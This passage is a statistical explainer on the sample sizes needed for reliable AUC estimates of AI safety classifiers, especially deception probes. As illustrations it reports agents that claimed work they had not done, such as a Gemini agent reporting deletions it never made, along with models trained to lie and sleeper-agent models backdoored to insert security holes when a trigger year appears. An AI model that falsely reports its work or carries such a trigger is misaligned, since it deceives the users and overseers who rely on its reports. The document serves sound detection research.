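# How many examples per class a reliable AUC needs when evaluating safety classifiers

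## What a cross-validated AUC measures

A safety classifier scores AI inputs, outputs or internal states to tell unsafe cases from safe ones, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Researchers build these classifiers to catch harmful requests, harmful answers and language models that mislead the people who use them. The unsafe cases are called positives and the safe ones negatives. Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). An AUC of 1.0 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, while random scores would give 0.5 on average. Safety researchers often compute the AUC by cross-validation, which lets them use one small set of labelled examples for both training and testing. That set may contain only a few dozen positives.

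### A probe for agent transcripts

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents everyday chores in simulated apps, such as returning an Amazon order, and complicated the chores with query limits, broken files or conflicting notices. Some agents reported work they had not done. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota in a mail-cleaning task, deleted nothing, and reported that all eligible threads were gone. A separate judge model compared each report with the run's log and labelled the run deceptive or not.

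The team then tried to detect such runs with a probe. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each fragment of text. The team replayed the finished transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the activations at one of its layers. A logistic regression scored each fragment by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results, and each transcript received the score of its highest-scoring fragment. On 332 real runs by Gemini agents, 37 with a false claim and 295 without, the probe reached an AUC of 0.979, which the results table lists without a margin of error.

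### From scores to an AUC

A classifier raises an alarm when an example scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under that curve.

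The area also has a meaning that is easier to work with. In 1982 Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed for medical tests that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a safety classifier, read positive and negative. To estimate that probability from a sample, compare every positive with every negative and count:

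AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

The numerator of the AUC is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians already used to compare two groups by rank. For example, four deceptive transcripts might have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Score of the positive | Negatives that score lower | Pairs in the right order |
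|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.80. The area under the curve is the same. As we go down the ranking, each honest transcript moves the curve a fifth of the way to the right, at a height equal to the share of deceptive transcripts already passed. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. Each step is 0.2 wide, so the area is 4 × 0.2 = 0.80.

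Each pair contributes 1/20, or 0.05, so without ties this sample cannot give an AUC between 0.80 and 0.85. A change to one transcript can move the AUC by more than 0.05, because the 20 pairs come from only nine transcripts. If the deceptive transcript at 0.3 had scored 0.75 instead, three pairs would have changed and the AUC would have been 0.95. Similarly, the agent probe's 37 positives and 295 negatives make 10,915 pairs, but each positive is in 295 of them and so accounts for 1/37 of the total, about 0.027. A single deceptive run at the bottom of the ranking would take 0.027 off a perfect score, which is more than the 0.021 between the probe's 0.979 and 1.

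The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold, which removes one source of mistakes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-ran a well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. After the correction, the share of deceptive answers caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. But a probe with a high AUC can still detect poorly at the strict thresholds a monitor would need. When Zhang and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe with the 0.979 AUC caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs.

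### Training, held-out scores and folds

A probe learns its weights from labelled examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a recipe in which a model receives the same factual statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers insert the statement as the model's own reply and record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. Logistic regression then fits weights to tell the two instructions apart.

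A probe's score on its own training examples is very weak evidence of how well it will classify new ones. The largest model in Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) has activations of 5,376 numbers, so a probe on them has 5,376 weights to adjust, and training on a few dozen examples can nearly always find weights that fit them. The probe should therefore be scored on held-out examples, which played no part in training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the usual method, which is to split the labelled examples into a training set for fitting the probe and a test set on which the auditor computes the AUC. Kumar had enough examples, 2,000 per dataset, to train on 60%, keep 20% for validation and test on the remaining 400.

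With 40 examples the same split would leave eight for the test. K-fold cross-validation gets around this by letting every example take a turn in the test set. For a pool of 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts and K = 5, it goes like this:

1. Shuffle each class and deal it into five folds, so that every fold holds four deceptive and four honest transcripts.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a probe on the other 32 transcripts.
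3. Score the eight transcripts in the first fold with that probe.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new probe from scratch every time.
5. Compute the AUC from the 40 held-out scores, either fold by fold with an average at the end (the within-fold AUC) or all together (the pooled AUC).

Those 40 scores came from five different probes, each trained on 32 transcripts. The developer would normally go on to use a new probe fitted on all 40, which nobody has tested. A cross-validated AUC therefore estimates how well a training procedure performs with a pool of roughly this size, rather than how well any one probe performs.

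The procedure includes every choice based on labelled results, such as which layer to use, which prompt to use, and how strongly to regularize the weights. Each of these choices belongs inside the cross-validation loop or on data that the final test never uses. Natarajan and colleagues show how much the selection method can change the AUC. Their standard probe had a mean AUC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. They picked a better one using 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each of three datasets, never used those examples again, and got 0.721. When they instead ran all their deception-specific probes on each dataset and reported the best, the mean was 0.797. They rightly call the last figure a post-hoc ceiling. Some of the gain comes from matching a probe to a kind of deception, and some may be luck from picking the best of many results.

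### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a team drew a thousand samples from the same source, each with 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, and computed the AUC on each. The standard deviation of those thousand AUCs is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies across repeated samples of the same size. A team normally has only one pool of examples, so it has to estimate the standard error with a formula or by resampling that pool.

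A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of such repetitions. If the estimates have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 20 examples in each class, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, which gives an interval from 0.66 to 0.94. The classifier could therefore be anything from nearly useless for most purposes to rather good.

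Kumar used the bootstrap, which simulates collecting the data repeatedly by resampling the existing examples with replacement. The probe on a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an AUC of 0.998, and 10,000 resamples gave an interval from 0.996 to 1.0. Such an interval reflects only the chance variation in which examples were drawn from that particular source.

### Why the pools are small

Examples of lies are easy to generate. Kumar produced a thousand deceptive examples per dataset by instructing models to deceive, and Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. But most of the concern in AI safety is about strategic deception, where an AI system tries to create a false belief to serve its own ends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples of strategic deception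 they need because they cannot label them with confidence. The paper describes three problems.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice misleads Alice, but probably without aiming to influence what she believes, much as a stick insect misleads birds. Distinguishing such a reflex from intentional deception requires checking how the behaviour changes with the circumstances, which is slow to do for each example.

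Many datasets also ask the model to lie as part of a role-play. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the President, and the reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. This reply would count as dishonest in a dataset, but it reads more like fiction, and writing a character who lies doesn't deceive anyone.

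A prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of the idea. They think the best description is that Gemini's belief about itself had changed, in which case its false answer was honest.

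In the same paper, Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds, including settling for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, taking labels from a model's written reasoning, and fine-tuning models to lie. They consider these useful but expect most to meet the same difficulties. Later work on models fine-tuned to lie supports this expectation. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained their own and kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the contrary belief. Their test sets were then small, with 78 target questions and 80 controls for one type of model, and 50 of each for another.

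Labels that take less work to produce can be wrong. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples in one of Kumar's datasets, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe scored about equally well on those examples and on the real lies, which suggests that it was detecting the instruction rather than the lying.

Positives are also scarce because many models seldom misbehave. Zhang and colleagues ran 477 pressured tasks on each of nine models. The judge found 114 deceptive runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5. These labels identify misleading reports but don't establish the agent's intent, so the number of confirmed strategic deceptions may be lower by the standard of Smith and colleagues. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a monitor for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no labelled deceptive examples.

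### Four meanings of "enough examples"

A developer with a finished probe may only want to know its AUC on more cases of the same kind. Here the probe is a fixed classifier, meaning that its scoring rule was final before anyone looked at the evaluation examples. All the uncertainty in the estimated AUC comes from which positives and negatives were sampled, and its size depends mostly on the number of examples in each class.

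Cross-validation estimates the AUC of a training procedure, which is harder to measure precisely than the AUC of a fixed classifier. If another team collected its own 20 transcripts per class, its training and test examples would both differ, and so would its probes. Even the first team would get a somewhat different AUC if it split its 40 transcripts into different folds. A pool can therefore be large enough to measure a fixed classifier tolerably well but too small to measure the training procedure.

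A cross-validated AUC may also be due to chance, or no better than an arbitrary classifier would achieve. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Geometry of Lies* by scoring the same examples with 1,000 random directions in activation space and recording the range that contained the middle 95% of the AUCs. One of their tests used 78 lies and 112 honest answers, all identically worded denials of knowing something. At the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, every detector they had built from role-played honest and deceptive characters had an AUC within the random range. An ordinary confidence interval around a cross-validated AUC does not include this comparison.

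Last, the pool may not represent the cases that matter, and more examples of the same kind do not fix that. Kumar's probe with the interval from 0.996 to 1.0 had an AUC of 0.215 on a dataset where models contradict their own beliefs, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Natarajan and colleagues measured AUCs from 0.374 to 0.984 for one standard probe, depending on the dataset. In the benchmark that Al Zami and colleagues used, a standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12 on a set in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. That set has 139 lies, too many for chance to explain an AUC so far below 0.5.

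## How the number of examples in each class sets the error

A fixed classifier, such as a finished probe that will not be retrained, has a single true AUC, A, on an unlimited supply of cases from one source. Its measured AUC on a sample of n₁ positives and n₀ negatives will be somewhere near A, with a standard error that depends mainly on A, n₁ and n₀.

### Why 400 pairs carry so little information

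With 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, the standard error at an AUC of A = 0.9 is about 0.051. These transcripts form 400 pairs, and if the 400 comparisons were independent, like coin tosses, the standard error would be √(A(1 − A)/400), or 0.015.

The comparisons are not independent, because each transcript takes part in 20 of them and one unusual score can make many of them wrong. If each pair gets a 1 when it is in the right order and a 0 when it is not, the measured AUC is the average of these 400 numbers. The variance of an average, which is the square of its standard error, depends on the covariance between its entries, a measure of how strongly they tend to rise and fall together. Here the covariance takes only four values.

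| What two comparisons have in common | Covariance | How many of the 400 stand in this relation to a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both transcripts (the pair itself) | A(1 − A) | 1 |
| The positive | Q₂ − A² | 19 |
| The negative | Q₁ − A² | 19 |
| Nothing | 0 | 361 |

Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives, and Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative. If the two comparisons were independent, each probability would equal A². In practice both are larger, because a positive that outscores one negative probably has a high score and will probably outscore another.

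Adding up the rows for any n₁ and n₀, and dividing by the number of pairs, gives the formula that Hanley and McNeil took over from earlier work by Bamber:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

The formula assumes that no positive example has the same score as a negative one. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* gives the version that allows such ties, which subtracts a quarter of the probability of a tie from the expression inside the brackets.

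Once each class has a few dozen examples, the A(1 − A) part hardly matters, and the rest simplifies to one term per class:

Variance ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ + (Q₁ − A²)/n₀

Some positives outscore nearly all negatives, and others outscore only half of them. Q₂ − A² is the variance of that share across positives. A sample averages the share over n₁ positives, so this part of the error shrinks as n₁ grows. The numerator of the second term is the variance, across negatives, of the share of positives that outscore each one, and that part of the error shrinks as the number of negatives grows.

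Hanley and McNeil's data show how much less information overlapping pairs hold than independent ones. A reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Those scans make 2,958 pairs, and the AUC had a standard error of about 0.03. About 100 independent pairs, with each scan used only once, would give the same precision, but they would require 200 scans instead of 109. By the same calculation, the 400 pairs from 40 transcripts hold about as much information as 34 independent pairs at an AUC of 0.9.

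### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Before collecting any data, nobody knows Q₁ and Q₂, because they depend on how the scores spread out within each class. Hanley and McNeil filled the gap with a model in which both classes have negative exponential scores, meaning that low scores are the most common and higher ones become steadily rarer. Under that model both quantities follow from A alone:

Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A)

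Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

For an AUC of 0.9, Q₁ is 0.9/1.1 = 0.818 and Q₂ is 1.62/1.9 = 0.853. Subtracting A², which is 0.81, leaves 0.0082 and 0.0426. With 20 examples in each class, the numerator of the variance is 0.09 + 19 × 0.0082 + 19 × 0.0426, or about 1.055. Dividing by 20 × 20 = 400 gives a variance of 0.00264, and its square root, 0.051, is the standard error. The same steps give the following standard errors.

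| Examples per class | AUC 0.7 | AUC 0.8 | AUC 0.9 | AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

A measured AUC of 0.9 on 20 examples per class has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 1.00. With 100 per class, the interval is 0.86 to 0.94. A team needs about four times as many examples to halve the standard error.

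Standard errors are smaller at high AUCs, but the estimate is also closer to the maximum of 1. At an AUC of 0.95 with 20 examples per class, adding the usual 1.96 standard errors gives an impossible upper limit of 1.02. Symmetric intervals like this become unreliable near 1 and are unusable when the measured AUC is exactly 1.0.

A probe's scores are unlikely to follow the exponential model exactly, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changed when they used bell-shaped or gamma distributions instead. For AUCs of 0.8 and above, the exponential model gave slightly larger standard errors than the others, and overestimating the error is safer than underestimating it. The formula also assumes that each example is drawn independently, which is a much more dangerous assumption for safety datasets because many examples may come from one template.

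Results from real probes can be used to check the Hanley–McNeil formula. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports bootstrap intervals for the AUCs of five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its deception test sets, AI Liar, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. For a probe with an AUC of 0.818 on that set, the bootstrap and the formula both give an interval from 0.70 to 0.93. On a larger set of role-played lies, with 371 examples per class, the best probe's AUC was 0.706, and both methods give 0.67 to 0.74. The methods differ near the top of the scale. For a probe with an AUC of 0.959 on AI Liar, both put the lower limit at 0.90, but the bootstrap's upper limit is 0.99 and the formula's is 1.01.

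We can also use the formula to calculate the missing margin of error for the agent probe that Zhang and colleagues tested. If we treat that probe as fixed, its AUC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 honest runs has a standard error of about 0.017. Very little of that error comes from the honest runs.

### When one class is scarce

Honest transcripts are easy to collect, but adding a couple of thousand to a test set with 20 confirmed deceptions (the positives) makes the AUC only slightly more precise. At an AUC of 0.9, going from 20 positives and 20 negatives to 20 positives and 2,000 negatives lowers the Hanley–McNeil standard error from 0.051 to 0.046. Adding negatives can't reduce the formula's term for the positives, which is 0.0426/20 in both cases. Going from 20 to 40 examples in each class would lower the standard error to 0.036.

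The exact benefit of extra negatives depends on the assumed distribution of scores, considerably more than it does in a balanced sample. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses a different formula, by Obuchowski, which gives a variance of (0.0468 + 0.0216/R) ÷ n₁ at an AUC of 0.9, where n₁ is the number of positives and R is the number of negatives per positive. As R grows, only the second term shrinks, approaching zero. A third option is to assume that scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, which gives Q₁ = Q₂ = 0.832 in the covariance formula at the same AUC. The table compares the standard errors for 20 positives.

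| Negatives | Hanley–McNeil | Obuchowski | Bell curves of equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.034 |

Adding negatives helps least under Hanley and McNeil's exponential model. At an AUC of 0.9, the model gives the positives' scores nine times the spread of the negatives', so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the positives. Swapping the class sizes therefore changes the standard error, which would be 0.021 with 2,000 positives and 20 negatives. If the scores instead follow bell curves of equal spread, each class contributes equally to the variance, and unlimited negatives can remove about half of it. Even then, adding 1,980 negatives reduces the error no more than adding 20 examples to each class. In all three columns, most of the gain comes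 from about the first hundred negatives.

The total size of a test set can therefore be misleading. With 1,000 examples split evenly between the classes, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.010. If only ten of the 1,000 are positives, the standard error is 0.065, not much better than the 0.074 for a test set with ten examples of each class. *Resolving power* (2023) plots the Hanley–McNeil standard error for different shares of positives and finds that the error is especially large when positives make up 1% of the sample. Its simulations produced intervals close to those from the formula.

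A small simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* shows the same pattern. It used 1,000 cases per run and 100 runs for each share of positives. The average AUC barely changed, from 0.759 with half the cases positive to 0.755 with 2.5% positive, so having few positives did not bias the estimate. But the standard error of that average rose from 0.001 to 0.005. A researcher has only one run, and the standard error of a single run is ten times that of a 100-run average, so it must have been about 0.01 with half the cases positive and 0.05 with 2.5% positive.

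This variation inflates winning scores in competitions. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) simulated a contest with the class balance of a melanoma challenge, where 3,000 test images included only 51 positives. Every simulated classifier had a true AUC of 0.90, but the best one scored 0.956 on average. Reporting the best of many probes tried on a test set with few positives can overstate its AUC in the same way.

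*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends using the AUC on unbalanced data against critics who object to its wide intervals. It accepts that imbalance widens the interval, but argues that anyone can calculate by how much, and that earlier comparisons found accuracy and several other popular measures to be more sensitive to imbalance. This defense seems right, because a shortage of positives would limit any measure of how well a probe ranks deceptive cases.

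### Estimating the two terms from the scores

After the evaluation, the scores themselves show how much the positives and negatives vary, so there is no need to assume a distribution. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the method that most researchers now use. They developed it for comparing several tests on the same cases, but it also gives the standard error of a single AUC:

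1. For each positive, compute the share of negatives that score lower, counting ties as half.
2. For each negative, compute the share of positives that score higher, again counting ties as half.
3. Take the sample variance of the first list, S₁, and of the second list, S₀, dividing by one less than the number of entries.
4. Variance of the AUC = S₁/n₁ + S₀/n₀.

*Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) calls this the method of "placements", because each share gives an example's place within the other class. The average of each list is the AUC.

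In the earlier example, four deceptive and five honest transcripts gave an AUC of 0.80. The four deceptive transcripts outscore fractions 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4 of the honest ones. The variance of these fractions, S₁, is 0.08, which contributes 0.02 after division by four. The five honest transcripts score below fractions 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1 of the deceptive ones. The variance of these fractions is 0.044, which contributes 0.009 after division by five. The two contributions add up to 0.029, for a standard error of 0.17. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.16. Nearly half of the variance in DeLong's version comes from the one deceptive transcript with a score of 0.3, whose deviation from the average accounts for two thirds of S₁.

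That sensitivity is a weakness in small samples, because four positives may happen to resemble one another, and the method will then give too small an error. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, examined how often this matters. He simulated tests with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 cases per group, five degrees of separation between the groups, and equal or unequal spreads. He ran each combination 5,000 times and, for each one, compared the actual variation in the AUC with the average estimates from Bamber's, Hanley and McNeil's, and DeLong's methods.

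With continuous scores and at least 25 cases per group, all three methods gave standard errors close to the true values. With fewer cases, the standard errors tended to be too small, particularly when the two groups' scores were far apart, as they would be for a promising probe. No method was best throughout, but DeLong's was usually the closest once the group averages were more than one standard deviation apart (an AUC of about 0.76 if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread).

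Cleves also tried scores with only four, six or eight possible values, such as a language model might give if asked to rate a transcript's suspiciousness on a short scale. Hanley and McNeil's method then gave larger standard errors than the other two methods, and often larger than the true variation. DeLong's method is the better choice for such coarse scores. The Hanley–McNeil formula is still very useful for planning a test set, when there are no scores yet to analyse.

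### What extra negatives are good for

Most transcripts that an AI company's agents produce will be honest. If a monitor that reads all of them flags even 1% of the honest ones, reviewers may have more false alarms than they can handle. Developers therefore care about the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and much of the ROC curve has no practical importance. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of detecting intrusions in network traffic, where harmless events can outnumber attacks by more than 1,000 to one. If the useful range stops at a false positive rate of 0.01%, then 99.99% of the area under the curve is irrelevant. The paper also illustrates how a classifier with a higher AUC than another can be worse in the range that matters.

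Bajwa and Poesio's results show a similar but milder contrast. On 500 high-stakes and 500 low-stakes prompts, two of their probes had practically equal AUCs of 0.962 and 0.968. At a 1% false positive rate, the first detected 39.8% of the high-stakes prompts and the second detected 68.4%.

Measuring this part of the curve takes many negatives. With 100 honest transcripts, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, and with 50, a 1% rate is impossible to observe. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio's tables mark the detection rate at 1% as not available for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives. AI Liar has 27 honest examples, well below that minimum.

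One hundred honest transcripts is a bare minimum, however. Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance and it flags one of 100 honest transcripts. An exact 95% interval for the true false positive rate is 0.03% to 5.4%. If the threshold flags ten of 1,000, the interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, and if it flags 20 of 2,000, the interval is about 0.6% to 1.5%. So the 2,000 honest transcripts are well worth having for estimating the false positive rate, even though they did little for the AUC.

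*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that measured true and false positive rates are only estimates, which researchers often forget when one class is small. It expresses the uncertainty as a coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the rate. For a false positive rate of 1%, the coefficient is about 100% with 100 negatives, 31% with 1,000 and 10% with 10,000. The same calculation for the true positive rate shows how many positives a test needs to reach a chosen coefficient.

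The number of positives still limits how precisely anyone can measure the detection rate. The agent probe caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at its strict threshold, or 19%, with an exact interval from about 8% to 35%. Adding honest runs would help to set the threshold correctly, but it would not narrow this interval.

### Training on a handful of positives

The discussion so far is about the examples used to evaluate a probe, not those used to train it. Training can require surprisingly few examples.

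Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes learn from one to ten positive examples. They had in mind a future in which developers have vast records of a model's good behaviour but only a few confirmed cases of misalignment, and they used two tasks as stand-ins. Probes on Gemma-2-9b learned to recognise spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct learned to recognise dishonest answers from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The researchers kept only examples where the model appeared to know the right answer, so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting the model's mistakes.

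Each type of probe was trained in two ways, either with equal numbers of positives and negatives or with the same few positives and many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The training was repeated with ten shuffles of the data. For the five types of probe with the highest AUCs, when there were one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. They also raised the detection rate at 1% false positives by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC was zero on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

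Extra negatives can thus help a probe learn even though they add little precision to its measured AUC. But the benefit did not clearly carry over to new kinds of data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, training with many negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 0.031.

They also asked another language model, gpt-4o-mini, to write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way improved the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Increasing the number of positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. Such near-duplicates may help with training, but they are poor substitutes for new positives in a test set.

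The test sets were separate from the training data, and half the examples in each were positive. The paper's text doesn't give their sizes, so readers can't calculate the standard error of its AUCs. The "handful" in the title refers only to training examples, which is clearer in the title of the 2025 workshop version, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and success on spam doesn't guarantee success on a new and complex form of misalignment.

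In a LessWrong post on probing methods, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 but always tested on another 300. They chose the settings using only the training examples. If half of the 300 test examples were positives, an AUC of 0.9 would have a standard error of 0.018, however many examples the probe was trained on.

In an older and more extreme case, Anthropic built a probe in 2024 from a single pair of sentences. The probe was tested on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to answer normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but to insert security holes into code when it gives the year as 2024. To build the probe, the researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the model's activations after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes". They subtracted one from the other to get a direction, then scored each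 new prompt by its position along that direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that would not with an AUC of 0.993.

The evaluation used separate datasets of coding questions and ordinary questions, with and without the trigger. The researchers computed the false positive rate for each dataset and reported the worst one. They also tried the method on a model without the sleeper training, and it correctly found nothing.

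One pair was enough because the difference between the two kinds of prompt was prominent in the model's activations. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953 without any training. Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they inserted the behaviour might have made the difference this easy to find, and that the same might not be true of a model that became deceptive on its own.

A probe can learn a prominent direction from very few examples, but measuring how often it ranks new cases correctly takes more. If the true AUC is 0.9, a test with three positives and unlimited negatives has a standard error of 0.12 under the Hanley–McNeil model, regardless of how the probe was trained. With ten positives, the standard error is 0.065. A team with 13 confirmed examples of deception might therefore do better to train on three and test on ten than the reverse.

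## When the measured AUC is 1.0 or close to it

Kumar's probe on a Gemma 3 model has a measured AUC of 0.998, and Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe has one of 0.993. On a small test set, a probe can have a measured AUC of 1.0 even if its true AUC is lower. Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.95 and its scores follow Hanley and McNeil's exponential model. With ten examples per class, it would rank every positive above every negative in about one test set out of four, and with 20 per class, in about one out of 25. The usual error bars don't reflect this uncertainty, because they have zero width when the measured AUC is 1.

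### Why the error bar disappears

Take 20 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, and suppose every deceptive one scores higher than every honest one. All 400 pairs are in the right order, so the measured AUC is 1. With A = 1, the three parts of the Hanley–McNeil formula are:

- A(1 − A) = 1 × 0 = 0
- Q₁ − A² = 1/(2 − 1) − 1 = 0
- Q₂ − A² = 2/(1 + 1) − 1 = 0

When the measured AUC is 1.0, the variance formula gives zero, whatever the class sizes. It does so only because it uses the measured AUC in place of the unknown true one. If the true AUC were 0.95, the correct standard error would be 0.036.

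DeLong's method gives the same answer. Every deceptive transcript outscores every honest one, so each transcript's share is 1 and both lists consist of twenty 1s. The variances of the lists, S₁ and S₀, are therefore zero, and the variance of the AUC is 0/20 + 0/20 = 0.

The bootstrap fails too. In any resample, every deceptive transcript still scores higher than every honest one, so the AUC is always 1.0 and even 10,000 resamples give an interval from 1.0 to 1.0. Debian's copy of the manual for pROC, an R package for ROC analysis, includes a warning that this result is misleading for both DeLong and bootstrap intervals, because the real variance is not zero.

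### A lower bound from matched pairs

A perfect result does rule out low values of the true AUC. For a fixed classifier, a simple argument shows which ones:

1. Match each positive with a different negative at random. If one class is larger, leave its extra examples out. This gives n pairs, where n is the size of the smaller class.
2. Each pair is in the right order with probability A, the true AUC. No two pairs share an example, so if the examples are independent, the pairs are too.
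3. The chance that all n pairs are in the right order is therefore Aⁿ.
4. If Aⁿ is below 0.05, a perfect result would be very unlikely. Setting Aⁿ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on the true AUC of 0.05^(1/n).

When the classes separate perfectly, every possible pair is in the right order, so it doesn't matter which matching the researcher happens to draw.

| Matched pairs, all in the right order | Lower bound on the true AUC |
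|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

To claim a true AUC of at least 0.99 on this basis, a developer needs 299 positives, 299 negatives and no errors. With n pairs, the lower bound on the true AUC is roughly 1 − 3/n when n is at least 20.

The bound is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions. It would be a mistake to apply it to all 40 transcripts, which would give 0.93, or to all 400 pairs, which would give 0.99. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) point out in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* that the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee when researchers use the total sample size, because an AUC compares two independent groups.

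The matched-pair bound is usually conservative, because it leaves out most of the pairs (380 of the 400 in this example). Under the exponential model, a perfect result with ten examples per class would give a lower bound of about 0.88 instead of 0.74.

But in one realistic case, the ignored pairs add no information. Suppose 10% of deceptive transcripts are of a kind that a probe scores below every honest transcript, and it scores the rest above every honest one. Its true AUC is 0.90. A sample of 20 deceptive transcripts will contain none of the missed kind with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the measured AUC will then be 1.0. That probability is exactly Aⁿ, so no method can guarantee a higher bound without some assumption about how the scores are distributed.

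The bound also doesn't apply when the model is refitted for each fold. The refitted models have overlapping training data, which makes the pairs dependent, and each model has its own true AUC.

### Intervals on the logit scale

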